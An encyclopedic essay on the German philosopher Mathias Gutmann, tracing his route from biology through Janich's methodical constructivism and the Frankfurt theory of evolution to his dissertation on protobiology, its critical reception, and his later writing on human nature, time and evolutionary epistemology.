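# Mathias Gutmann: from biology to a chair in the philosophy of technology

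## Training in biology and the school of Peter Janich

Mathias Gutmann (born 1966) is a German philosopher who writes about the basic concepts of biology, about human nature and about technology. He trained as a biologist, earned a doctorate in philosophy under Peter Janich at the University of Marburg, and is now professor of the philosophy of technology at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in south-west Germany.

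Biologists rarely end up in a chair in the philosophy of technology. The most likely explanation for Gutmann's move is two schools of thought he took up in the 1990s. Janich taught that a science grows out of what people can already make and do, so a philosopher of physics has to start with workshops and instruments. The Frankfurt theory of evolution, which Gutmann's philosophy dissertation defends, describes the animal body as a working machine. Both made technical activity a key to understanding nature well before Gutmann had a post with "technology" in its title.

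In December 1993 Gutmann signed a paper on the concept of species, Weingarten and Gutmann (1993), *Artbegriffe und Evolutionstheorie*, as "Dipl. Biol.", the holder of a German diploma in biology, roughly a master's degree. The co-author, the philosopher Michael Weingarten, signed as "Dr.", so Gutmann presumably had no doctorate yet. KIT now lists two doctorates for Gutmann, a Dr. phil. in philosophy and a Dr. phil. nat. in natural science. IxTheo's library authority record, *Gutmann, Mathias 1966-*, lists a dissertation in a biology department, followed by a dissertation and a habilitation (the further German qualification that traditionally entitles a scholar to a professorship) in philosophy at Marburg. Neither KIT nor IxTheo gives the university, year or subject of the biology doctorate, so these remain unconfirmed.

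Gutmann published his doctoral dissertation in philosophy as a book in 1996. In *Buchbesprechungen*, a long and rather irritated review, Kummer (1999) confirms that Gutmann wrote it under Janich.

### From Erlangen to Marburg

Janich's philosophy came out of the Erlangen School, which began at the university in Erlangen, Bavaria. The mathematician and philosopher Paul Lorenzen joined his friend, the philosopher Wilhelm Kamlah, there in 1962. In *Operation and Predicativity*, Heinzmann (2021) writes that their joint textbook, *Logische Propädeutik* ("Logical Propaedeutic", 1967), became "a kind of manifesto" of the school, and he counts Janich among its first members. Janich became a professor at Konstanz in 1973 and moved to a chair at Marburg in 1980. Gutmann entered the school at Marburg, a generation after it began.

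Its programme, methodical constructivism, began as a complaint about language. In the lecture *Konstruktivismus*, Lorenzen blamed much philosophical confusion on the careless use of educated words such as "empirical", "reality", "object" and "explanation". He argued that people pick up these words from books, never settle what they mean, and then argue past one another. The programme aimed to rebuild the vocabulary of science from the ground up, in an order that anyone could follow and check. Thiel (2005), in *Paul Lorenzen und das konstruktive Denken*, stresses that the founders wanted this thinking to develop through live dialogue rather than one-sided lectures.

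The Erlangen constructivists started from everyday shared life, in which people already know how to handle things and how to talk. Zitterbarth (1991), in *Der Erlanger Konstruktivismus in seiner Beziehung zum Konstruktiven Realismus*, describes two other starting points that they rejected. One was to analyse a finished theory, complete with its technical language. The other, which goes back to Aristotle, was to rest everything on phenomena that are supposed to be self-evident. In the constructivists' approach, a teacher introduces the first terms by pointing to examples and counterexamples. Each later step may use only what earlier steps have supplied or what everyday practice already provides, so definitions cannot be circular. When two people later disagree about a word, they can settle the matter by going back to the situation in which they learned it.

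On this view, a statement is true if every competent person of good will could agree to it in a discussion free of pressure and dogma. A theory is justified if its initial statements could win such agreement and the rest follow from them in order.

In *Wirklichkeit und Konstruktion*, an abstract written from inside the school, Gutmann gives the programme's rules as freedom from gaps and freedom from circles. He places the programme in a line that runs back through Edmund Husserl's late phenomenology and Johann Gottlieb Fichte to Plato, and insists that it was always more than an analysis of scientific language. Its aim was to retrace how a scientific theory comes to be built.

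### Protophysics and the three plates

The programme's best-known success was in the theory of measurement, which Lorenzen, Janich and others developed under the name of protophysics. A physicist who tests a theory by measuring needs instruments, and someone has to know how to make them before the first measurement. Zitterbarth explains that a reading taken with an instrument therefore cannot refute the theory that guided the instrument's construction. Protophysics is this prior theory for length, time and mass, and its practitioners regard it as a priori, meaning independent of experimental results. Janich's main contribution was a monograph on time. According to the foreword to its English edition, no task of protophysics is more central than understanding the practical art of time measurement.

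Length is the simplest example. Measuring it requires a straight edge, and a straight edge is where two flat surfaces meet. The problem is how to make the first flat surface without another to copy.

Flat surfaces can be made by grinding together three hard bodies, A, B and C, each with one roughly level side. A is ground against B, then B against C, then C against A, and the cycle is repeated until every side fits each of the other two however the bodies slide over one another. Two bodies would not be enough, because a shallow dome and a hollow of the same curvature also fit together and slide freely. The third body excludes this. If A bulged outward by some amount *h*, B would have to be hollow by *h* to fit A, and C would have to bulge by *h* to fit B. But C must also fit A, and two bulging sides cannot lie flush, so *h* must be zero and all three sides are flat.

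Engineers do work this way. *The testing of plane surfaces*, a paper on workshop practice, opens by stating that there is no other way of originating a true plane. The procedure is philosophically interesting because its instructions contain no geometry. An apprentice who understands "body", "grind" and "fit" can follow them.

The idea of defining a plane by the procedure for grinding one came from Hugo Dingler (1881–1954), a physicist and philosopher whom the Erlangen School counted among its forerunners. Torretti (1978), in *Hugo Dingler's Philosophy of Geometry*, quotes Dingler's argument from 1911. If a teacher answers the question "What is a plane?" by pointing at a finished plate, the pupil cannot tell whether the colour or the small scratches are part of being a plane. If the teacher starts to make one, the pupil can see what matters and what the surface ought to be. Because no real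 plate is perfect, the school added a step it called ideation, in which the geometer passes from the grinding procedure, with its limited tolerance, to the ideal that grinding can only approximate, and reasons about that ideal. Schlaudt (2014), in *La réception de Hugo Dingler par l'École d'Erlangen*, sees the school's achievement as recovering and refining the rational core of Dingler's pragmatism.

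Torretti raises a difficulty for the example. Everyone expects a plate ground in one workshop to fit a plate ground in another from a different set of three bodies. That expectation rests either on long experience, which would put an empirical fact at the base of a supposedly a priori science, or on some deeper necessity, which the grinding rule alone does not supply. The short argument about *h* does not resolve the difficulty, because it already uses geometry, and a constructivist who offered it as the foundation of geometry would break the rule against circular reasoning.

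In 1961 Lorenzen tried to make Dingler's idea exact. He defined a plane as a surface whose points are geometrically indistinguishable, so that whatever holds of the plane and one of its points holds of the plane and any other. Torretti admires the clarity of this but replies that the result is still a system of axioms, as open to interpretation as any other. Janich went further in 1976, arguing that a geometry grounded in practical operations must be Euclidean. Torretti objects using Janich's own definition of a "corner" as a solid with three flat faces at right angles. If three such corners are fitted together to enclose most of a gap above a flat table, a fourth will fill the last angle snugly in Euclidean geometry. In other geometries it will not, because there three right angles do not guarantee a fourth. The rules for making corners do not determine whether the fourth will fit, so Torretti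 considers it a fact about the world that real corners do.

These objections seem right about the uniqueness of Euclidean geometry. They do not refute the more modest claim that measurement presupposes instruments which people have made to a norm, and Gutmann's later work relies on little more than this claim. Zitterbarth concludes from it that if experiments take place in conditions people produce, physics is chiefly knowledge of things people have made. In this view, the laws of physics work like principles for building machines, and the central task of physics is to make technology possible. This conclusion also bears on Gutmann's path to Karlsruhe.

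A biologist faced the harder problem of whether the school's method works in other sciences. Zitterbarth credits the school with deep analyses of arithmetic, geometry, logic and the measurement of time, but finds that it struggles to reach binding results elsewhere. *Protoscience and Reconstruction* gives the usual reason for doubt, which is that most sciences, unlike physics, do not build their main theories on a few basic quantities. Biology has no equivalent of the metre for which a standard could be manufactured. Gutmann's 1996 dissertation nevertheless proposes a "protobiology" modelled on Janich's protophysics.

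### The turn to culture

At Marburg, Janich and his pupils reworked the programme under the name of methodical culturalism. They still held that science rests on everyday practices, but now stressed that these practices have a history. Grinding, weighing and timekeeping are skills that people invented, improved and handed on. Zitterbarth had worried in 1991 that a single purified language for all disciplines would leave too little room for the variety of approaches that the humanities need. A philosophy that begins from historical cultures can more easily admit such variety.

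The word "culture" also signalled Janich's opposition to naturalism, here the view that natural science can wholly explain knowledge, time or human nature. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine had proposed in 1969 that the study of knowledge should itself become a branch of empirical science. Janich (2006), in *Wissenschaft und Leben*, answers that whoever wants to study science empirically must first decide which activities count as science. Without a norm for that choice, any group can be called scientific, and the researcher will find in the chosen group only the criteria used to choose it. A follower of Quine would probably accept that this is circular but deny that it does harm, arguing that nobody has a firmer starting point than our best current science. The dispute depends on whether workshop practice is a firmer one, as Janich thought. A chapter by Kirstin Zeyer in the same volume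 reports one of his reasons, which is that theories come and go but laboratory instruments have improved with great continuity. Histories of science written around theories tend to overlook this. Gutmann contributed a chapter to the volume on Dingler and the theory of descent.

Janich opposed naturalism, which is why he objected when his approach was confused with radical constructivism. That younger movement grew out of biological work on the brain, and its supporters hold that each mind constructs the world it knows. Zitterbarth thought the two constructivisms were compatible. Janich (1997), in *Methodical constructivism*, calls radical constructivism naturalistic and its claims and means "totally different" from those of the methodical approach. Radical constructivists use biology to explain knowledge, but a biologist who came to Marburg to study with Janich had to explain how people come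 to have biological knowledge in the first place, without assuming any biology.

### The Frankfurt theory

The biology Gutmann brought into this setting was itself a minority position. Its main founder was Wolfgang Friedrich Gutmann (1935–1997), a zoologist at the Senckenberg research institute in Frankfurt and, according to Kummer's review, Mathias Gutmann's uncle.

The Frankfurt theory starts from the mechanics of soft bodies. An animal is largely fluid inside flexible walls. Fluid hardly compresses, and under pressure it pushes equally in all directions, so a body with nothing to brace it would round up into a ball. Any other shape needs fibres and muscles to hold it. When the muscles that ring an earthworm's body contract, for example, the worm becomes thin and long, and when its lengthwise muscles contract, it becomes short and thick. The form of such a body is a balance of forces in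 which each part helps to keep the others in place. In *Darwin's Marvelous Idea*, Kummer summarises the Frankfurt view as treating organisms as machines that exist to gain the energy they need to go on existing.

On this view, an animal is a machine that cannot stop running to be rebuilt, so every intermediate form in its evolution has to work. A biologist who proposes a line of descent must therefore show, stage by stage, how one hydraulic construction could turn into the next while the animal stayed alive. The Frankfurt group used economy to determine the direction of such a series, looking for changes that let the body do the same work more efficiently. They thought the traditional method of comparative anatomy, which infers kinship from corresponding parts, was insufficient for this purpose.

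Mainstream evolutionary biology, the synthesis of Darwin's theory with genetics, explains change through populations. Individuals vary, some leave more offspring than others, and over generations the population comes to suit its environment. W. F. Gutmann opposed this account in *Die Evolution hydraulischer Konstruktionen* (1989), whose subtitle sets "organismic change" against "old Darwinist adaptation". He argued the case in a 1993 paper, accepting that populations vary but denying that anyone can deduce the change of living constructions from population processes or the formation of species. In his view, the construction sets the limits within which variation can occur and determines the order in which new constructions can follow.

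Researchers outside Frankfurt also had doubts about adaptation. Tamborini (2020), in *Challenging the Adaptationist Paradigm*, describes several German morphologists (students of organic form), among them the palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher, who studied how structures arise and so challenged the neo-Darwinian framework. The critics disagreed about how far to take the challenge. Other researchers who used the name constructional morphology, some of them at Tübingen, agreed that the body's construction restricts its evolution. They found this entirely consistent with natural selection, because construction limits which variants can occur and selection works on those that do. The Frankfurt group wanted a theory that explains evolution mainly by construction. The group's best argument is that counting offspring cannot show whether a half-altered body would hold together. Its appeal to economy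 is weak, since the explanation still depends on selection if a more economical construction replaces a less economical one because its bearers do better.

Mathias Gutmann's early work belongs to this circle. According to the foreword to *Artbegriff versus Evolutionstheorie* (1993), a working group on evolution research founded in Darmstadt in July 1990 drew on both the Tübingen and the Frankfurt morphologists. The volume came out of the group's first symposium and contains the species paper by Weingarten and Mathias Gutmann and W. F. Gutmann's paper on the limits of population processes. Weingarten also edited two books with W. F. Gutmann in these years.

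Their shared vocabulary made the Frankfurt theory and Janich's constructivism seem more clearly related than they were. In Frankfurt a "construction" is a body, while in Erlangen and Marburg it is a concept built by rule. Kummer reports that W. F. Gutmann was drawn to the constructivist label for a time but eventually distanced himself from it, probably because he saw that he would still have to say what kind of reality a biological theory describes. Mathias Gutmann's dissertation argues that the theory did deserve the label.

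## Species, organisms and the 1996 dissertation

In their 1993 paper on the concept of species, Weingarten and Gutmann argue that a species is a logical class, which people make by comparing things, and that a class cannot evolve. Most biologists would say that species do evolve. According to the paper, this view appeals partly because people wrongly assume that the only alternative is that individuals evolve, and nobody has explained how a single animal could. The title of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* also seems to support the view. Yet Darwin wrote in the same book that he applied the term "species" to sets of similar individuals arbitrarily and for convenience, and that it did not differ essentially from "variety", a remark that Weingarten and Gutmann take literally.

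On their account, a comparison always involves two objects and a standard that somebody chose beforehand. A botanist who sorts plants by number of stamens, for example, treats any two plants with six stamens as interchangeable. If the descendants of one of them have five, they fall outside the class of six-stamened plants, but the class itself does not change.

### Linnaeus, Buffon and the breeder

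Eighteenth-century naturalists found that the more exactly they described a specimen, the less their description fitted any other. Expeditions also brought back collections that filled the gaps between known forms, until nature looked like one unbroken series. Linnaeus avoided both problems by giving up the claim to capture nature's real order. He declared the reproductive organs to be the constant feature and recorded the number, shape, relative size and position of their parts. Weingarten and Gutmann admire this as a method, but they criticise those who forgot that somebody had chosen the standard. The French botanist Michel Adanson hoped to reach a natural order by drawing up many such classifications and grouping the organisms that came out as neighbours in several of them. Weingarten and Gutmann reply that the resulting groups are as man-made as the classes they combine.

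That reply is inadequate, because if many independently chosen traits yield the same groups, the agreement needs an explanation, and common descent is the obvious one.

Linnaeus's rival Buffon held that an organism's species depends on how it comes into being. On this view, horses belong together because horses produce horses in an unbroken line, and because the same "organic molecules" circulate through their bodies. Each body works like a mould that shapes the molecules passing through it. Food or climate may make two members of a species look quite different, and Buffon allowed that such differences could grow until a classifier in Linnaeus's tradition would count a new species. But he held that the moulds stay the same, so his species could not evolve either.

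Lamarck and Cuvier then shifted attention from traits to organisation. Lamarck treated life as a state of organisation that doesn't depend on a special substance. Cuvier asked how organs work together and introduced criteria for how well they do so. Weingarten and Gutmann object that types of organisation are still classes, defined by a new standard. Cuvier also regarded reproduction purely as a means of preserving the species, so he had no mechanism by which a function could improve.

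Weingarten and Gutmann argue that Darwin found the solution by taking breeding as his model. A pigeon breeder works with a few birds rather than a species, deciding which to pair and seeing how this affects the offspring. If breeding is the model for evolution, the theory may not use a term that has no counterpart in breeding. Breeding does involve groups of variants that reproduce and so give rise to new groups of variants, and such a reproductive unit can evolve. Darwin had no good word for this unit and kept using "species". "Population" would serve, but Weingarten and Gutmann complain that the founders of the modern synthesis took the word over from the older notion of a race, a subdivision of a species, instead of deriving it from breeding.

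Species come back into biology only afterwards, as divisions that somebody makes in a line of descent for some purpose. A biochemist who classifies by chemical compounds and a geneticist who sequences DNA can study the same organism and be talking about different objects. Several concepts of species can therefore coexist, which Weingarten and Gutmann do not consider a defect.

The zoologist Rainer Willmann defended the opposite view at the same symposium. In his contribution to *Artbegriff versus Evolutionstheorie*, he grants that anyone can invent species concepts based on traits to suit their interests, but his own criterion is reproductive isolation. A species begins when a group of populations becomes completely isolated from its nearest relatives, and it ends when it splits in two or dies out. Such a break happens whether or not anyone makes comparisons, so Willmann concludes that species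 are real and that all evolution takes place within them.

The argument about comparison does not apply to this position. Weingarten and Gutmann answer it better in their questions to another speaker, Peter Beurton. Some field studies had found that gene flow between plant populations little more than ten metres apart hardly exceeds one per cent, which seems too little to hold a species together. Beurton proposed that selection holds it together by spreading advantageous genes. Weingarten and Gutmann welcome the mechanism but object that Beurton calls the same thing a population, a species and a "species population" without explaining how he arrived at any of these terms. One could also ask Willmann how he arrived at the term "population", since he uses it to define species. But a biologist can supply a missing definition, and Willmann's isolated group looks very much like the reproductive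 unit that Weingarten and Gutmann say can evolve. They still disagree about whether biologists find such units or construct them. Weingarten and Gutmann say that biologists construct them, and describe their own sketch of how this works as a promise to be kept later.

### The argument of the dissertation

Marburg accepted Gutmann's dissertation in 1995. In the 332-page published version, *Die Evolutionstheorie und ihr Gegenstand* ("The Theory of Evolution and Its Object"; Gutmann 1996), he sets out both to criticise Darwinian theory and to give the Frankfurt theory a foundation in Janich's philosophy.

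The book's first part attacks empiricism, the view that knowledge starts from what the senses deliver ready-made. Its targets range from John Locke's account of abstraction to the idea that evolution itself explains why people can know anything. The questions to Beurton contain a short example of this kind of criticism. Ernst Mayr, one of the founders of the synthesis, had written that taxonomists no longer make groups but discover those that evolution has produced. Weingarten and Gutmann answer that Mayr first isolates his organisms and their traits by analysis and then mistakes the result for something he found in nature.

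Gutmann also rejects the critical realism of Karl Popper, for whom theories are fallible guesses about a world that exists independently of the guesser. Kummer remarks that most biologists would probably profess this view if they professed any. Gutmann considers Popper's position logically inconsistent and infers that the theory of evolution needs a new, constructivist foundation. On this approach, one asks what makes a biological statement possible, given what biologists want to know and how they find out, instead of whether it is true. The inference is too strong, because a fault in Popper's version would not refute other kinds of realism, and a biologist can ask how a statement came about and still want to know whether it is true.

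In the second part, Gutmann argues that the species concept is circular. Biologists describe evolution as the change of species, but they explain why two organisms belong to the same species by appealing to their common evolution. Each term depends on the other, so neither explains anything. This is a fair criticism of definitions by descent, but it has less force against Willmann's criterion, because one can find out whether two living populations interbreed without knowing anything about their past.

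Gutmann then analyses the reasoning of Darwin and of the synthesis. He retraces Gregor Mendel's experiments in order, from choosing a trait and producing pure lines to breeding successive generations of hybrids. The order matters because Mendel's familiar three-to-one ratio in the second hybrid generation appears only if someone has first produced two lines that breed true. People have to make a pure line, like a ground plate, before the science that relies on it can begin.

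### Protobiology

In the third part, Gutmann presents his constructive proposal, protobiology. It begins with two kinds of practical skill, neither of which depends on a theory of evolution. Breeders keep animals, set aims, choose methods and learn where the limits lie. Engineers build, run and improve machines, and here Gutmann discusses Sadi Carnot's work on the steam engine at some length.

Gutmann (2004), in *Uexküll and contemporary biology*, restates the procedure in English. Suppose a farmer uses a horse to pull loads. In everyday language, the horse runs, pulls and eats. An engineer can redescribe it as a unit that generates force, with tendons that transmit the force and legs that apply it. The engineer may then treat a leg as a lever. A muscle pulling with force *F* at a distance *a* from the joint balances a load *L* at a distance *b* when *F* × *a* = *L* × *b*. If *b* is ten times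 *a*, the muscle must pull with ten times the force of the load, but the foot moves ten times as far as the point where the muscle is attached. Such a leg is therefore poor for hauling and good for speed. Gutmann concludes that people ascribe a function to a body part when they apply a model with some use in mind, and that the function is not a natural property of the part.

Gutmann then moves from the part to the whole animal. The parts of a machine must stay in contact to transmit force, and he calls the corresponding requirement on a body "coherence". He calls an open list of the animal's movements, such as swimming, running and digging, its "bionomy". An animal becomes a "construction" once a biologist has described it as a coherent mechanism for such movements, and two animals have the same "form" if they have the same construction. All these terms belong to the biologist's standardised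 language. In Gutmann's view, animals do not "have" structures before someone applies a model to them.

"Model" has two senses here, as Kummer's summary makes clear: a procedure for making something, and the norm that the finished thing ought to meet. Kummer gives the example of balls, which differ when made in different ways but all approximate the ideal sphere of geometry. The various forms of animal organisation are supposed to approximate the design of a fully workable organism in the same way. The comparison is of limited help, because a geometer can state the norm for a sphere exactly (every point on the surface is equally far from the centre), but nobody can name a single design that both a mussel and a horse approximate. The norm for organisms can hardly be more than that the parts cohere and the body works, and many different bodies meet it.

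Ideation is the step from imperfect products to a norm, as when a geometer moves from ground plates to the ideal plane. In 1993 Weingarten and Gutmann had already contrasted it with abstraction, arguing that abstraction yields species, whereas biologists need ideation to arrive at populations. Gutmann extended the contrast to chemistry with Gerd Hanekamp, who worked on that science in Janich's Marburg circle, in their 1996 paper "Abstraktion und Ideation", on the meaning of basic terms in chemistry and biology (Philosophie.ch, *Mathias Gutmann*). Janich had already sketched a "protochemistry" in *Protochemie* (1994), leading from the everyday handling of substances to modern chemical theory, and had sorted chemical terms into four types according to how chemists define them and what they refer to. Hanekamp published a book on protochemistry in 1997.

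Gutmann uses the fourth part of the dissertation to show that the Frankfurt theory meets protobiology's requirements. The 2004 article describes how to reconstruct a line of descent. The biologist starts with at least two constructions of living animals and looks for a rule that would transform one into the other, by improving the construction or adapting it to different work, as an engineer would. The biologist then reasons backwards to possible predecessors, and every intermediate stage has to be "fit for work". One such series, by two other researchers, begins with a segmented, worm-like body and leads to starfish, sea urchins and sea cucumbers. Biologists can say which features mark the evolutionary change only when the series is complete.

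Gutmann concedes that the method can yield more than one predecessor for the same animal. Mechanics can rule out a history in which some ancestor could not have moved or fed, but to identify the actual history among those that remain, a biologist needs fossils, genes or the shared features that the method puts last.

### Kummer's objections

In his 1999 review, Christian Kummer calls the whole approach ingenious but disputes most of it. He accepts that Gutmann has found a circularity in the species concept, but not that this discredits research into similarity. Idealist morphologists such as Wilhelm Troll compared organisms using a "type" that they did not derive from descent. They kept the type provisional and revised it as they made more comparisons, so that it could both register change and serve as a standard for measuring it. Kummer thinks Gutmann should have engaged with this tradition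 instead of offering a sterile analysis of concepts that do not fit together.

The dissertation does discuss morphology, with sections on Cuvier, "formalist" morphology and the idea of a body plan. The 1993 paper also contains a reply, that a type is one more class and depends on a chosen standard. But this reply works best against a fixed type, because a morphologist who keeps revising the standard still knows that it is a standard.

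Kummer also suspects that protobiology contains a circular argument of its own. Breeding is supposed to introduce the organism as the object of evolutionary biology. But Gutmann does not let readers understand breeding as biologists do, and says that it gets its meaning from protobiology, whose task is to introduce the organism. Kummer finds no account at the end of the third part of how the two fit together.

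In 2004 Gutmann in effect answers Kummer, though he does not mention him. He distinguishes everyday talk about animals, the standardised language of biology, and the technical and physical knowledge that leads from one to the other. He argues that no vicious circle arises, because people can build a lever without biology, and breeders can describe their animals and aims without a biological theory. Many breeders today know genetics, but this does not affect his argument, because his starting point is methodological, not historical. The argument rebuts the charge that protobiology presupposes biological theory, but it does less to show how the two practices combine. Breeding concerns changes over generations, while the machine model describes a single body at work, and in 2004 Gutmann discusses the machine in much more detail.

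Kummer loses patience with the dissertation over taxonomy. It allows for "pharmacological" species alongside biological ones, depending on the interest that guides the classification. Kummer calls this either trivial, because anyone can sort things by various criteria, or wrong, because taxonomists try to find the place that a species has in evolution. Species have that place because they arose from one another, not because taxonomists assign it to them. Gutmann could answer from the 1993 paper, where the line of descent comes first and only its divisions depend on human purposes. But in the dissertation he explicitly leaves aside the reconstruction of the concept of kinship. Kummer would gladly have given up Carnot and several other digressions for it, and he complains that the book moves from descent to the organism without convincing the reader that it must. This is his most damaging criticism,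 because Gutmann announces a critique of Darwinism, and common descent is the part of Darwinism that most needs an answer.

Kummer's deepest disagreement is about what living things are. He describes them as active beings that produce themselves, unlike screws or elementary particles, and thinks this is the real reason Janich's protophysics cannot simply carry over to biology. If organisms produce an order among themselves, biologists have to discover at least some of it.

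In 2004 Gutmann discussed a closely related idea from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who thought that each animal constructs its own environment and fills it with meaning. Gutmann objects that people can describe an animal in this way only by analogy with what they themselves do. He therefore keeps the description but qualifies it with "as if", so that animals behave as if they were acting and using signs, just as biologists treat them as if they were machines. This reasonably explains how people come to talk about animals, but it leaves open Kummer's question of what the animals are. Gutmann's own starting point, the everyday language of breeders, also favours Kummer to some extent. It already includes what animals do, and a breeder soon meets one that refuses to pull or to mate. The animal's activity is part of the description until the biologist translates it into mechanics.

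Finally, Kummer found the prose intolerable. He lists wilful punctuation, mannerisms such as *zuvörderst* ("first and foremost"), invented words such as *kultürlich* (roughly "cultural", formed to match *natürlich*, "natural") and sentences that can barely be parsed. He had tried repeatedly to read the book over two years, and he doubted that this kind of philosophical instruction was suitable for biologists. Some of what he took for gaps in the argument may therefore have been failures of explanation. The 2004 article, which sets everyday terms beside their scientific counterparts in a short table, is much easier to follow.

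## Habilitation and the work on time, human nature and intelligent design

After the dissertation, Gutmann completed a habilitation in philosophy at Marburg and began to write about people as well as animals. Few dates from these years are certain. IxTheo lists the habilitation's field but not its year or thesis title. *Erfahren von Erfahrungen* ("Experiencing Experiences"), published in 2004, may have grown out of the habilitation, since German scholars usually publish their habilitation theses, but the connection is unconfirmed. Gutmann may also have held a post at the Europäische Akademie in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, an institute that studied the consequences of science and technology, and a junior professorship at Marburg, but neither is confirmed. Gutmann did edit a book that came out of the academy's work.

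### Human nature

In *On Human Nature* (2002), Grunwald, Gutmann and Neumann-Held argue that science cannot replace philosophy on the question of what human beings are, though they do not deny the value of scientific progress. Armin Grunwald is a specialist in technology assessment and Eva Neumann-Held a philosopher of biology. The book presents the main results of a symposium that the academy held in spring 1999, with further chapters by invited authors. Its subjects include cognitive science, developmental biology, the Human Genome Project and the role of technology in human life. The editors wanted researchers in these fields to talk to one another, without deciding in advance whether biology or philosophy should have final authority.

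Gutmann's own chapter is titled "Human cultures' natures", according to a profile on the website Phenomenological Investigations. Its subtitle mentions "culturalist anthropology", which means Janich's methodical culturalism applied to human beings. Gutmann (2007), in *Konstruktion oder Evolution der Zeit?*, refers readers to this chapter for the difficulties with the word "nature". The word can mean the essence of a thing, whatever natural science describes, or the opposite of what people have made. A geneticist who sequences human DNA is studying human nature in the second sense, but it takes a further argument to conclude that the sequence contains what is essential to being human. A naturalist could accept these distinctions and still doubt that the essence of human beings is independent of what science describes. If language is essential to human beings, for example, then what biologists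 learn about language and the brain has some bearing on that essence.

Gutmann also worked with the philosopher Gerhard Gamm on Helmuth Plessner (1892–1985), one of the founders of philosophical anthropology. Plessner had studied zoology, and he tried to place human beings within a general account of living things. In his view, an animal lives from the centre of its own body, whereas a human being can also step back from that centre and look at it. A Marburg methodical culturalist would doubt the order of this account, which begins with life and arrives at people, because methodical culturalism starts from people who already breed animals, build machines and talk about both. Gutmann's 2004 objection to Uexküll, that people describe animals by analogy with themselves, also starts from people.

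### Time and clocks

The 2007 paper applies the same approach to time. It appeared in *Rechtsgeschichte*, a legal history journal. That is an odd place for an essay largely about biology, though its last pages concern how historians and biologists tell stories of origins.

Gutmann argues that "time" is a reflection term, a noun that sums up an open list of expressions for describing processes and names no additional object. In German it takes the definite article, as "the table" and "the glass" do, so it seems to name a thing one can point to. But anyone who tries to point to time ends up pointing to a process, such as the sun crossing the sky or water running out of a vessel. The expressions people use to describe such processes are of three kinds. Modal expressions place an event in the past, present or future, ordinal ones say what came earlier or later, and durative ones say what took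 longer. While someone is drawing a line, a contract they signed beforehand is past and one they will sign tomorrow is future. Gutmann thinks speakers must be able to use modal expressions before they can use the others.

Physics is a harder test of this idea than biology. Two identical clocks run at different rates if one is at sea level and the other is on a mountain, and physicists explain the difference by the geometry of space and time, not by a fault in either clock. Gutmann could redescribe the result as a relation between two processes, but he would still have to explain why the relation holds. He limits the paper to biology and does not discuss the case.

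To compare durations, people need a standard. The usual suggestion, a regular natural process, is circular because nobody can tell which processes are regular without some way of measuring regularity. Janich's protophysics avoids the circle by treating the first clock as an apparatus for producing motion. Its maker has to know whether it works properly, so Janich proposed a criterion that resembles Lorenzen's definition of a plane. Let *v* be the motion of a pointer, *s* and *s′* any two of its positions, and *a* any statement about motion that can be made without referring to a clock. If *a* holds of *s* in *v*, it must also hold of *s′* in *v*, so that no stage of the motion differs from any other.

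As with the ground plates, ideation leads from the even motion of an actual device to ideal uniform motion. Janich defines a clock as a device whose pointer moves uniformly. The motion need not repeat, since hourglasses and water clocks work without any cycle. The common definition of equal durations by periodic processes is therefore unnecessary as well as circular.

Gutmann adds that makers can keep several such devices in step by controlling technical features that do not themselves involve time. Torretti's difficulty about the ground plates also applies here. A maker can control the width of an hourglass's neck and the size of the grains, but people had to learn from experience that glasses which match in these respects also run out together. The rule for building a clock gives makers a goal, but it does not guarantee that clocks built in different workshops, on different principles,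 will agree.

### Molecular clocks and the order of evolution

Biologists describe many natural processes as clocks, including the daily leaf movements of the broad bean and the hatching rhythm of fruit flies. Gutmann accepts this as long as it is understood that a process becomes a clock when somebody uses it as one, after testing it by the criteria for built devices. Neither a bean plant nor a wristwatch produces time. He starts with devices because people can control them. His point is about justification, not about whether people built clocks before they looked at the sky.

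The molecular clock is the most instructive case. Researchers noticed that amino acids in certain proteins, including haemoglobin, had been replaced at a roughly constant rate in many lines of mammals. If the rate is constant, the number of differences in these proteins between two living species indicates how long ago their ancestors separated.

Suppose fossils show that two groups split 90 million years ago, and one of their proteins now differs at 18 sites in every hundred. Both lines have been changing since the split, so each has changed at 18 / (2 × 90) = 0.1 sites per hundred per million years, ignoring repeated changes at the same site. If the protein differs at 6 sites per hundred in another pair of species, their split dates, at the same rate, to 6 / (2 × 0.1) = 30 million years ago. If an older fossil then pushes the first split back to 120 million years ago, the rate falls to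 0.075 and the second split moves to 40 million years ago, even though the protein data are the same.

Gutmann concludes that molecular dating requires prior knowledge of rocks and fossils, and that this knowledge must not depend on the molecular dates it is supposed to support. The rate of molecular change also varies. He quotes a textbook estimate that fruit flies change five to ten times faster than most vertebrates, so a rate taken from one group may give badly wrong dates for another. Molecular dating is still useful, because geologists can date rocks by radioactive decay, independently of proteins, and a clock calibrated on one split can then date another that left no fossils.

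Gutmann brings time into his account of evolution even later. He compares two uses of the verb "develop". When people say that Watt developed the steam engine, they can state what he started from (Newcomen's engine), what he changed, and by what standard the result was better. Saying that a chicken develops from an egg is a metaphor, which Gutmann thinks people can explain only with knowledge gained from making things. He grants that the egg needs no further help from anyone. An embryologist could use this point against him, since a description of dividing cells explains a good deal about the chicken without mentioning a maker.

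The dissertation's method reconstructs a line of descent backwards from living animals, which yields an ordered series of constructions without dates. Gutmann argues that this series becomes a history only in a second step, when the biologist reads the order as a sequence in time and uses the reconstructed animals to interpret fossils. The argument therefore starts with the living animal, which comes last in the history. People easily forget this when they tell the story from the beginning. The warning is useful, but the procedure also carries a risk. If the series guides the interpretation of the fossils, the fossils become a weaker test of the series. Independent dates are therefore important, because they can show that the order was wrong.

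### The argument against evolutionary epistemology

All this prepares an attack on evolutionary epistemology, the view that the basic categories of human knowledge are products of evolution. Immanuel Kant had argued that people do not learn space and time from experience, because they need both to have any experience. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz interpreted this biologically, arguing that the categories come before experience for each individual, but that the species acquired them over its history and they fit the world as a horse's hoof fits the steppe. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson similarly argued that a monkey that misjudges the branch it is jumping to will soon die.

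Gutmann replies with a dilemma. Evolutionary epistemologists make the validity of statements about space and time depend on biology. He argues that, to be consistent, they must also make the distinction between true and false depend on it. But the biology they rely on has to be valid already. If its validity does not depend on the distinction between true and false, it is no longer empirical knowledge, and the theory of evolution becomes a dogma. If it is empirical, it presupposes the distinction it was supposed to explain, and the explanation needs further biology that presupposes the distinction again, which leads to an infinite regress. Erhard Oeser, a defender of evolutionary epistemology, accepts something close to the first option. He describes evolution as a background theory that nobody can refute directly, although its derived parts are testable. Gutmann objects that there is no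 single theory of evolution that could have this status.

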